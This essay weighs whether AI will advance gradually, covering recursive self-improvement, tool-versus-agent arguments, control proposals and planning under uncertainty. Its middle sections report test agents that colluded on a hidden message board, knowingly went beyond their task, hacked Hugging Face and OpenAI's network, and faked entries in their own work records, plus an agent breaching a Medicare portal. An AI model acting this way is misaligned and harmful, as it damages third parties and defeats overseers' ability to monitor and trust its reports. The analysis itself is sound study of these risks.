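### When AI speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement is the most serious challenge to the gradual view because it could increase the growth rate. How much the rate rises depends on the parts of research that AI does not speed up.

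Imagine a research project that takes 100 days. AI can do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster, which reduces it to 0.9 days. The other 10 days involve something AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for an experiment. The project now takes 10.9 days, so research goes about nine times faster. In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when p is 0.9.

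| Share of research AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

This helps explain why automating a lot of work has so far changed less than people expected. Narayanan observed in September 2026 that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need software engineers and release new features only moderately faster. If writing code used to take 30% of engineers' time, for example, doing it instantly would make them only 1.4 times as fast. He expects the same pattern in AI research. He thinks AI will take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving people with the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks.

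The formula also shows how the gradual view could be wrong. Raising the automated share from 50% to 80% lifts the ceiling from 2 to 5, but raising it from 90% to 99% lifts it from 10 to 100. Automation could therefore advance steadily for years with modest effects, then have enormous effects as it reached the last few per cent. Whether this happens depends on what work remains at that point. AI might learn to judge which experiments to run, if that is what remains, but if the remaining work is waiting for computers to finish those experiments, cleverer AI would help only by finding experiments that need less computing.

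Nobody knows whether AI will keep improving gradually. Alexander calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model, and thinks it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress but not a fast takeoff.

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026), by Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four other academics, is more dismissive. It responds to a paper by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which predicted fully automated AI research by 2028. The six academics object that bottlenecks might turn up in model design, hardware, data or basic concepts that cognitive science has not yet discovered. That is a good reason to doubt the 2028 prediction. But they call the expectation of AGI soon "baseless",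 and a list of possible bottlenecks does not show that any of them exists. They also ask why machines should work out how to build better machines when people have not. One answer is that AI systems have already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for years.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) concedes more to the sceptics but still expects superintelligence by 2030. He says that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that it is naive to think GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. These weaknesses are evidence against an intelligence explosion only if AI-assisted research cannot fix them.

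More fundamentally, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even successful self-improvement would run into bottlenecks outside AI, such as drug trials, regulators and customers' habits. But in a footnote to their AI as Normal Technology guide, they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) recommended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. An organisation that adopts the gradual view should probably adopt this condition too.

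### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic have found

Google DeepMind's figures are the best evidence for steady progress. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 report in Decrypt, the company had found no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

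These findings fit the formula. If code changes were a fair sample of research, and AI did 12% of the work instantly but gave no help with the other 88%, research would go only 1.14 times as fast. An increase that small would be hard to see in an index. AI must give some help with the 88%, so this estimate probably understates the effect.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

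The two statements can both be true. New improvements may be getting harder to find, so a company might need a lot of help from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate. The interview may also refer to gains made since October. If the statements do conflict, the October findings deserve more weight because they include measurements, whereas "a major factor" is vague. But the company is still reporting on itself, and six weeks is a short time for its public position to change so much.

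According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the index, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

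According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent bottleneck, but the measurements mostly cover tasks with clear answers. invertedpassion (2026), *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, also warns that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and stood to gain from the appearance of acceleration. Even so, invertedpassion thinks a crude form of recursive improvement is under way, partly because AI agents help produce the practice tasks that companies use to train new models.

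Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. By the formula, AI would have to do about 41% of the research if it did its share instantly, or 80% if it worked about twice as fast as people. Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If research consisted only of writing code, and Claude wrote its share instantly, progress would have been five times as fast.

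AI is probably speeding up AI research, by an amount that varies between companies and is still fairly modest. That is compatible with the gradual automation Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low.

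### Why mathematics has changed sooner than the economy

In 2026 AI transformed research mathematics within months. Genewein and colleagues list some of the results. AI proved that the equations for a flowing fluid can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. It also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the system found the proof on the third day of a run.

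The wider economy seemed to have changed little. Kapoor and Narayanan's May essay cites the journalist Derek Thompson's evidence that American GDP growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

Mathematics escapes most of the speed limits. A proof needs no factory, regulator or customer, and its discovery requires nobody to reorganise a department. Above all, a computer can check it. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. That would be hopeless in most jobs, but with a reliable checker the system can try 500 times and discard the failures. Its chance of succeeding at least once is

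1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A hospital cannot do this with diagnoses. It could generate 500 for a patient, but no program can pick out the correct one, and the patient can't try 500 treatments. Progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will replace doctors. It is a better guide to software, where automatic tests can catch many errors. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-driven project that rewrote 500,000 lines of code in another programming language in under two weeks.

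The proofs weaken one argument for gradual change, that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They also show how steady improvement can produce sudden results, because a conjecture stays open until someone proves it. A mathematician who judged AI by how many famous problems it had solved would have had very little warning.

Average economic growth in 2026 is only weak evidence for the gradual view, because Alexander would also have predicted it. He does not expect AI to do most jobs until the late 2030s.

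### Observations that would favor either view

The most useful evidence would be a result that only one side expects. For recursive self-improvement, the main question is whether acceleration spreads. If METR's figure for all developers rose from 1.4 towards 2 or 3, and growth in computing power and staff could not explain the rise, the gradual view would be hard to defend. It would be stronger if Anthropic fell back to its old rate while AI did a growing share of its research, because that would suggest that a bottleneck was limiting progress.

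At Google DeepMind, 88% of code changes need a person, and this share is also worth following. If it fell to 20% while the company's capability index kept rising at the same steady rate, that would be good evidence for Narayanan's view that automating tasks does not automate progress, but if the index began rising faster, that would be good evidence against it.

For diffusion, the time an organisation takes to put a new tool to work matters more than the number of users. Alexander's argument for a short gap implies that this time will shrink as AI learns to install itself, connect to old records and train staff. If hospitals needed two years to introduce scan-reading software in 2026 but two months in 2028, the comparison with electricity would look much weaker. It would look stronger if they still needed two years despite far better software. Large job losses in many industries at once would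 also count against gradual change, but losses confined to a few occupations, such as translation, would not.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of what remains unpredictable is due to chance. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems in Metaculus's comparison on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. If AI systems improve no further, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the limit, though AI reached it quickly. If AI pulls well ahead of the professionals, people were further from the limit than they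 assumed, and other kinds of judgement may have more room for improvement too.

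## Whether more autonomous tools remain tools

Anyone who prepares for gradually more autonomous tools assumes that they will still be tools in ten years. Steady progress does not guarantee this. If an organisation lets its software do slightly more on its own each year, people may eventually make very few of the decisions.

Talk about AI tools often confuses the forecast that AI will stay tool-like with the policy that people should keep it tool-like. Huang's remark that people should treat agents as tools could mean either. The policy matters most if the forecast is wrong, because nobody would need a law to keep AI tool-like if it were going to stay that way regardless. A hospital that relies on the forecast can buy scan-reading software and assume that doctors will go on making the diagnoses, while one that adopts the policy has to keep paying doctors to make them, perhaps long after a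 cheaper arrangement becomes available.

### Karnofsky's proposal

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected AGI to maximise some measure of how good the world is, and wanted researchers to find a safe measure before anyone built AGI. Karnofsky thought this plan reckless. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

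Karnofsky suggested building AI that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then explains the calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, so he expected they could build AGI without the instructions to act. He thought people should picture AGI as a tool of this kind by default.

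Karnofsky had been told that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power over rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, because applying it would slow them down. The remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a reasonable answer to the institute, but in giving it Karnofsky accepts that people may not choose tools even if tools are safer. His answer therefore supports a policy of favoring tools but weakens the forecast that AI will remain a tool.

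### The replies from Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, accepted that an AI which only suggests plans might be the best design. But he thought it was much less safe than it sounded, mainly because the tool would have to explain its plans to people. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but explaining why would have meant describing a search through an enormous number of positions. If an AI recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not work out for themselves that the protein would fold as promised. A laboratory could test the protein, but nobody can run a trial of advice about how to govern a country for thirty years.

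Programmers might require answers that people can understand. The program would then choose its words for their effect on the reader, which brings back the problem of trickery. If it were scored on how well things turned out, a false explanation that led the reader to do the right thing would score higher than a true one that did not.

Yudkowsky also argued that software normally acts without waiting for human approval. Computers reallocate their memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares on their own. People notice the software that consults them, but in most cases getting human advice takes too much time or effort, or the advice adds too little.

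Bostrom discussed a similar design, an "oracle" that only answers questions, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom agreed that such a system is fairly easy to confine and that people can check some of its answers with little effort. But it might steer its users towards easier questions or try to simplify the world to make it more predictable, and people could misuse even a safe oracle. Bostrom also warned that a tool searching for good plans would start to find dangerous ones once it was clever enough.

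Karnofsky later moved towards his critics' view. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Modern training methods also made it very hard to see why a system had reached its answer. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk than before that it would prove infeasible.

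### Why customers and developers prefer agents

Gwern Branwen, who writes on AI and statistics, goes further than Yudkowsky, arguing that even if people can build safe tools, agents will outcompete them because agents earn more and learn better.

The argument about earnings starts from what customers want. Someone who opens Google Maps wants to get somewhere, and directions are a substitute for being driven there. Human approval also takes time. If an AI takes 50 minutes over a task and a person takes 10 minutes to check the result, checking takes a sixth of the total time, and that share grows as the AI gets faster.

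| Speed of the AI | AI's work | Person's check | Gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 21 times faster |

A manager who sensibly kept the check at first would face much more pressure to drop it later, even if errors were just as harmful as before.

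The check may also become less useful. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the computer suggested moves and the person picked among them. By about 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly help by preparing openings. People who supervise a very good system also lose practice, like drivers who follow satellite navigation and no longer know the way.

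A less obvious argument is that agents can learn more efficiently. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, whereas an agent can choose what to look at next, which experiment to run and how long to think. Similarly, a drug trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial does. Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

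The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, but people who prefer tools worry that it may not have. It also compares performance without considering accidents. A customer who has to pay for an agent's mistakes may prefer a slower tool, and Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may delay agents. So the argument is good evidence of a constant pressure towards agents, but it does not show that people will always choose them over tools.

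### Drexler's many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, rejected the choice between one powerful tool and one powerful agent. He objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a single mind pursuing a goal, an idea borrowed from idealised models of human decision-makers. He expected many AI services, each doing a bounded task such as translating documents, designing a circuit or checking that design for faults. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself.

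Unlike Karnofsky's tools, these services could act. A service might order parts or drive a lorry, but it would have a limited job, a budget and a stopping point. Drexler thought the services together could eventually do anything a superintelligence could. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 bear out

Branwen was right about the demand for agents. Leading AI companies now sell them, and some developers leave them working overnight. But people still do much of the steering and checking, both in Holloran's projects and at Google DeepMind.

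Karnofsky's two steps can still be separated, since the same model can either suggest a command or run it. But we can no longer safely assume that the first step is free of trickery, because developers don't write out a modern model's measure of success as they would for a route planner. Training shapes it, sometimes in ways they did not intend.

Drexler's picture fits surprisingly well with how people use AI. Customers use an agent for a job and it stops when the job ends, while research speeds up through thousands of separate jobs. But a few general models now do most of these jobs, so a fault in one model can appear in thousands of services. An accident in July 2026 also showed that giving each agent a bounded task does not keep them separate.

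### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack computer systems, with weaker safeguards than its products have. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's designers had not intended.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

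Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face just to learn more about the automatic scorer. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents also looked for ways to disguise their actions in the records of their work, and Wijk and colleagues found small faked entries in about 7% of the records they evaluated. The records were so long and numerous that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Yudkowsky's worry about answers that people cannot check therefore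 applies to the investigation too.

The intruders obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and then broke into part of OpenAI's own research network, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company says its customers' data was not affected. It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some training and promised closer monitoring. OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training that rewarded complicated cheating, and partly to agents that rarely gave up. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

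Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was.

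### The Australian Medicare portal

Another break-in had already happened in June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data on Australia's public health insurance, and reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026).

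The delay in disclosing the breach caused as much anger as the breach itself. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) notes that OpenAI revealed it only in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worry inside the government too. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that his government now plans a dedicated regulator.

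### Two readings of the incidents

People who want to prepare for present systems can point out that all this happened before OpenAI released Astra and without any agreement that AGI had arrived. An organisation that was waiting for AGI before it reviewed its security would have been too late. The remedies, such as better isolation, faster detection and prompt reporting, did not depend on a date for AGI. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, published a notice on the opportunities and risks of AI agents three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

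But the agents did not behave like tools. Their goal came from people in one sense, since they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. They decided everything else for themselves, including whom to attack and whether to continue after recognising that they had gone beyond the task. OpenAI itself describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". A planner who expects "tools that do a little more" will probably picture software that does its assigned job slightly better or worse, and would have had no reason to expect hundreds of separate jobs to merge into a joint attack on another company.

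The investigators were surprised too. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things that Cotra had got wrong beforehand, including the scale of the attack, the agents' motives and their willingness to make sacrifices for one another. Cotra had expected a few agents to have escaped separately in search of answer keys. Cotra thinks the incident, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Cotra also thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that the world may not get such a clear warning again.

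The 50% figure is an impression, because nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. The list of surprises is better evidence, since it comes from someone who studies AI risk professionally and still expected something much milder. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls the incident the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly.

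A hospital can learn only so much about its own software from what happened in July. OpenAI had asked these agents to break into things, had reduced their safeguards and had let some of them reason for an extremely long time. The model mainly responsible was an experimental one that OpenAI had never planned to release. Software that drafts reports on chest scans has a different job and far fewer opportunities to cause harm. Still, agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private data during the attack, and the Medicare portal belonged to a government that had no part in any test. Planners should prepare for the systems that exist, without assuming that a system is safe because it is called a tool.

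### Aguirre's plan to keep AI a tool

If AI will not remain a tool on its own, people could try to keep it one. The most detailed proposal is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Aguirre interprets AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks each is manageable without the others, and that the greatest danger comes from a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

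| What the system has | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| One property | A bot that bids in auctions; a small language model; AlphaGo, which plays only Go | Allowed, with the lightest rules |
| Autonomy and generality, but limited intelligence | A trustworthy personal assistant of modest ability | Allowed, with ordinary liability |
| Autonomy and intelligence, but a narrow job | A self-driving car | Allowed, under the rules it already faces |
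| Generality and intelligence, but little autonomy | An expert system that answers questions and cannot act | Allowed, with ordinary liability |
| All three at a high level | Full AGI | Kept out unless its makers can guarantee control |
| All three far above human level | Superintelligence | Prohibited |

Aguirre wants guaranteed limits on what any system with some autonomy can do. Such a guarantee would include a probability of failure and a good reason to believe it, as engineers provide for aircraft. OpenAI plainly had no such probability for its July tests.

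He would enforce the plan in four ways.

- Companies would report how much computation they use to train and run large models.
- Governments would cap that computation, at first at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total and 10²⁰ a second. When he wrote, nobody had trained a system as large as the first cap allows.
- Anyone who builds or runs a system with all three properties would be strictly liable, which means paying for any harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. In some cases executives could face criminal charges.
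- Developers would need licences, and the most capable systems would have to meet safety requirements before anyone built them.

The caps rely on the chip industry being very concentrated. One company makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another makes most of those chips. The chips could also be built to reveal their location, or to stop working unless someone renews their permission. So a government could enforce a cap by dealing with a few large companies, without watching every programmer.

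Aguirre is frank about the weaknesses of the caps. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the most capable AI, then after five years

10²⁷ / 2.5⁵ ≈ 10²⁵

operations would do what 10²⁷ do now. That is the level at which he would merely require a report. To keep the same systems out, governments would have to lower the cap about a hundredfold in five years, while better chips made even the lower cap easier to reach.

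The boundaries in the table are also less firm than they look. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and intelligent system that nobody can easily make autonomous. The expert system in the fourth row could become a full AGI if someone connected it to software that carries out its suggestions. This is Karnofsky's separable second step, which is as easy to add as to leave out. Strict liability handles this better than a technical definition, because the person who adds the autonomy would have to pay for the results. If it had applied in July, Hugging Face could have claimed for its losses without showing that OpenAI had been careless.

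### Whether competitors would go along

The usual objection is that restraint only gives the advantage to someone else. If one company keeps people in charge of every decision, a rival that uses agents will be faster and cheaper, for the reasons Branwen gave. Similarly, China may go ahead even if the United States holds back.

Aguirre gives his answer in "Engineering the future", the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on what to build instead. He thinks AGI would take power away from whoever built it, so a race between the two countries would only settle "which nation superintelligence gets first". In his view, each country has a selfish reason to stop, and an agreement only has to reassure each that the other has stopped too. He would spend the money on a programme comparable to Apollo for secure and controllable AI.

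This is a strong answer about superintelligence, provided that leaders believe it. A president who sees a fair chance of controlling a superintelligence and using it to rule the world may prefer to take the risk. Aguirre concedes that the record of stopping great powers from developing a technology they badly want "isn't great".

The answer is weaker for agents slightly below his threshold. These are probably controllable most of the time and would bring immediate profits, so a firm would gain from building them. Liability deals with this fairly well within one country, where all competitors face the same law, but it does nothing between countries without an agreement.

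Keep the Future Human accepts that restraint would also delay cures for diseases, and calls this "a real cost". Aguirre argues that almost everyone would still get the benefits if people waited until AGI is safe, but patients who died in the meantime would not. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how likely one thinks disaster is, and people who work on AI disagree enormously about that.

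### Losing influence by small steps

Aguirre's plan addresses AI that escapes human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose control even if AI always did as it was told.

The argument starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, resign, refuse an order or shop elsewhere. As AI takes over each role, that influence shrinks. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, for example, has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated.

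Autonomous tools could stop being just tools without anyone intending it. Suppose a hospital lets software draft its scan reports because drafting is tedious. Doctors find few mistakes, so the hospital lets the software send routine reports unsigned. It then trains fewer radiologists, since there is less for them to do, and later lets another program decide which scanners to buy, because that program has the best data on how they are used. Each decision saves money and may well help patients. After fifteen years, hardly anyone at the hospital could explain how it decides who gets treated. Courts, banks and ministries could do the same, each under pressure from others that have already done it.

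Kulveit and colleagues also expect a loss of human influence in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to influence laws, which could make it easier to replace more workers. So the process might speed up even if each step stayed small. The AI systems could still be "tool-like" in a strict sense, because people would formally keep the final decisions while understanding less and less about them.

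### Whether people can take tasks back

One reply is that people can reverse any of these handovers. If the software performs badly, the hospital can go back to using doctors. The Netherlands, for example, returned to paper ballots in the late 2000s after campaigners showed that its voting computers were insecure.

But the Dutch case was unusually easy. People can learn to count ballots in an evening, the faults were simple to demonstrate and no rival country gained an advantage from faster counting. Taking a task back requires people who notice the problem, still know how to do the work, can accept the slower method and have the authority to insist on it.

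Skills are the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a hospital's radiologists train for ten years and then work for 30, with equal numbers at every stage of their careers. The hospital stops taking trainees, then resumes ten years later. Students who had already started keep qualifying for the first ten years, but the next group will not qualify until year 20. During the second decade, a third of the radiologists retire and nobody replaces them.

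That shortage is serious but not permanent, so the reply is partly right. The remaining two-thirds may be a bigger problem. If they have spent twenty years approving reports that were nearly always correct, they may no longer be good at reading scans alone, like the players in advanced chess.

Competition makes a reversal even harder. The hospital in the earlier table could restore its ten-minute check with little loss of speed while the AI took 50 minutes. But if the AI took 30 seconds, restoring the check would make the work take 21 times as long as at competitors that skipped it. Aguirre thinks whole technologies are also extremely difficult to withdraw once they have spread.

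Authority handed to AI may be the hardest thing to recover, because people would need influence to take it back. Workers can demand changes when employers need them, but a strike by people whose work AI already does would not stop anything. People could still vote, which is a good reason to think democracies would reverse some handovers, but they would have to do so before voters came to depend on AI for the information they vote on.

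Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI can eventually replace people in nearly every role. If Narayanan is right that people will keep the hard-to-define work between tasks, employers and governments will still need them, and they will keep much of their influence. Even then, taking back one task from AI in one hospital is far easier than taking back a thousand across an economy, because any organisation that does so alone becomes slower than the rest.

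## How to decide when the date is unknown

Waiting for better evidence is safe if the warning time will be longer than the lead time. A hospital might need two years to retrain its staff. If it will know three years ahead that software will take over their work, it loses nothing by waiting. If it will know only one year ahead, it has to start before it can be sure.

London's flood planners face this problem with rising seas. On current projections, the defences that will protect the city at the end of the century have to be working by 2070, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, a British government web page. The planners originally gave themselves until 2050 to choose between options such as a new barrier across the Thames, but they moved the deadline to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction.

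Sea level rises slowly, and gauges measure how fast. Nobody has a comparable gauge for AGI, so a planner has to guess both how likely AGI is and how likely a useful warning is before it arrives.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an event such as AI becoming able to do a hospital doctor's intellectual work would cost an unprepared organisation 200. Preparing costs 10 and cuts the loss to 100. The event has probability p. If it is coming, the organisation has a probability w of getting a warning in time to prepare. There are no false alarms.

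An organisation that prepares now pays 10 whatever happens, and loses another 100 if the event comes. Its expected cost is

10 + 100p

An organisation that waits pays nothing unless the event comes. It then loses 110 if it had a warning and 200 if it did not, so its expected cost is

p × (110w + 200(1 − w)) = p(200 − 90w)

Preparing now costs less than waiting when p is above 10/(100 − 90w). When p is 20%, preparing now costs 30, and the last column below shows the cost of waiting.

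| Chance of a useful warning (w) | Prepare now if p is above | Cost of waiting when p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 31 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 23.8 |
| 1 | never | 22 |

If two planners both put the event at 30%, the one who expects a warning with probability 0.5 should therefore prepare now, and the one who expects it with probability 0.9 should wait. The disagreement over gradual change is largely about w, the probability of a warning. Nearly every organisation will see the change coming if AI takes decades to spread through the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but hardly any will if Vinge's hard takeoff happens in under 100 hours. Depending on w, it can make sense to wait even if AGI is fairly likely, or to prepare today even if it is unlikely.

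The value of w also depends on how long the preparation takes. A hospital that can replace its software in six months will almost certainly have enough warning to do so, but it may get no useful warning about how many radiologists to train. It can improve its chances by shortening the lead time, even if it learns nothing more about AI. Suppose a radiologist trains for ten years, and only the last five are specialist training. If students learn general medicine first and choose a specialty afterwards, the hospital can wait five years before deciding how many radiologists to train.

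Such flexibility can be worth more than half the price of the preparation. When p is 20% and w is 0.5, the organisation's best choice is to prepare now, at a cost of 30. If it could raise w to 0.9, it could wait instead, at a cost of 23.8, so it should be willing to pay up to 6.2 for the improvement.

### False alarms and preparations that go out of date

In practice, warnings are sometimes wrong. Suppose that when the event is not coming, there is a 30% chance of a false alarm, which leads the organisation to spend 10 unnecessarily. Waiting becomes less attractive, and the threshold for preparing now falls from 53% to 44% when w is 0.9. False alarms do more damage if managers hear so many that they ignore half of all true warnings. In that case, w falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the threshold falls to 17%, even before counting the money wasted on earlier alarms.

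One reason to wait is that preparations can go out of date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, from October 2025, the technology analyst Ben Thompson complains that the Biden administration expected AI to advance very quickly and so chose to "fire off a bullet that we can fire once", at the expense of relations with China. He asks what happens if the change takes 10, 20 or 30 years instead. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, replies that he doesn't know what will happen, but that acting is worthwhile because his range of possible dates includes early ones.

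Both have a point, and the example can show when each applies. Let r be the chance that a preparation made now will still work when the event comes, and suppose the organisation can prepare only once. Preparing now is better when p is above 10/(100r − 90w). With w at 0.5, the threshold is 18% if the preparation is certain to still work and 40% if the chance is 70%. If the chance is only 50%, preparing now is never better. Moskovitz's reason is therefore good enough for preparations that last, such as training people to test AI systems. It is weaker for measures like export controls on chips, which may become less effective as the other country learns to make its own.

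### Whether the probabilities mean anything

These calculations are only as reliable as the estimate of p. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, as car insurers do, or by using a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have neither, so they must rely on judgement.

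Those judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, even after months of argument. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers very close to zero.

Forecasters' track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster overstates every risk below 1%, some by a factor of thousands. Yet a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the rule that squares each error.

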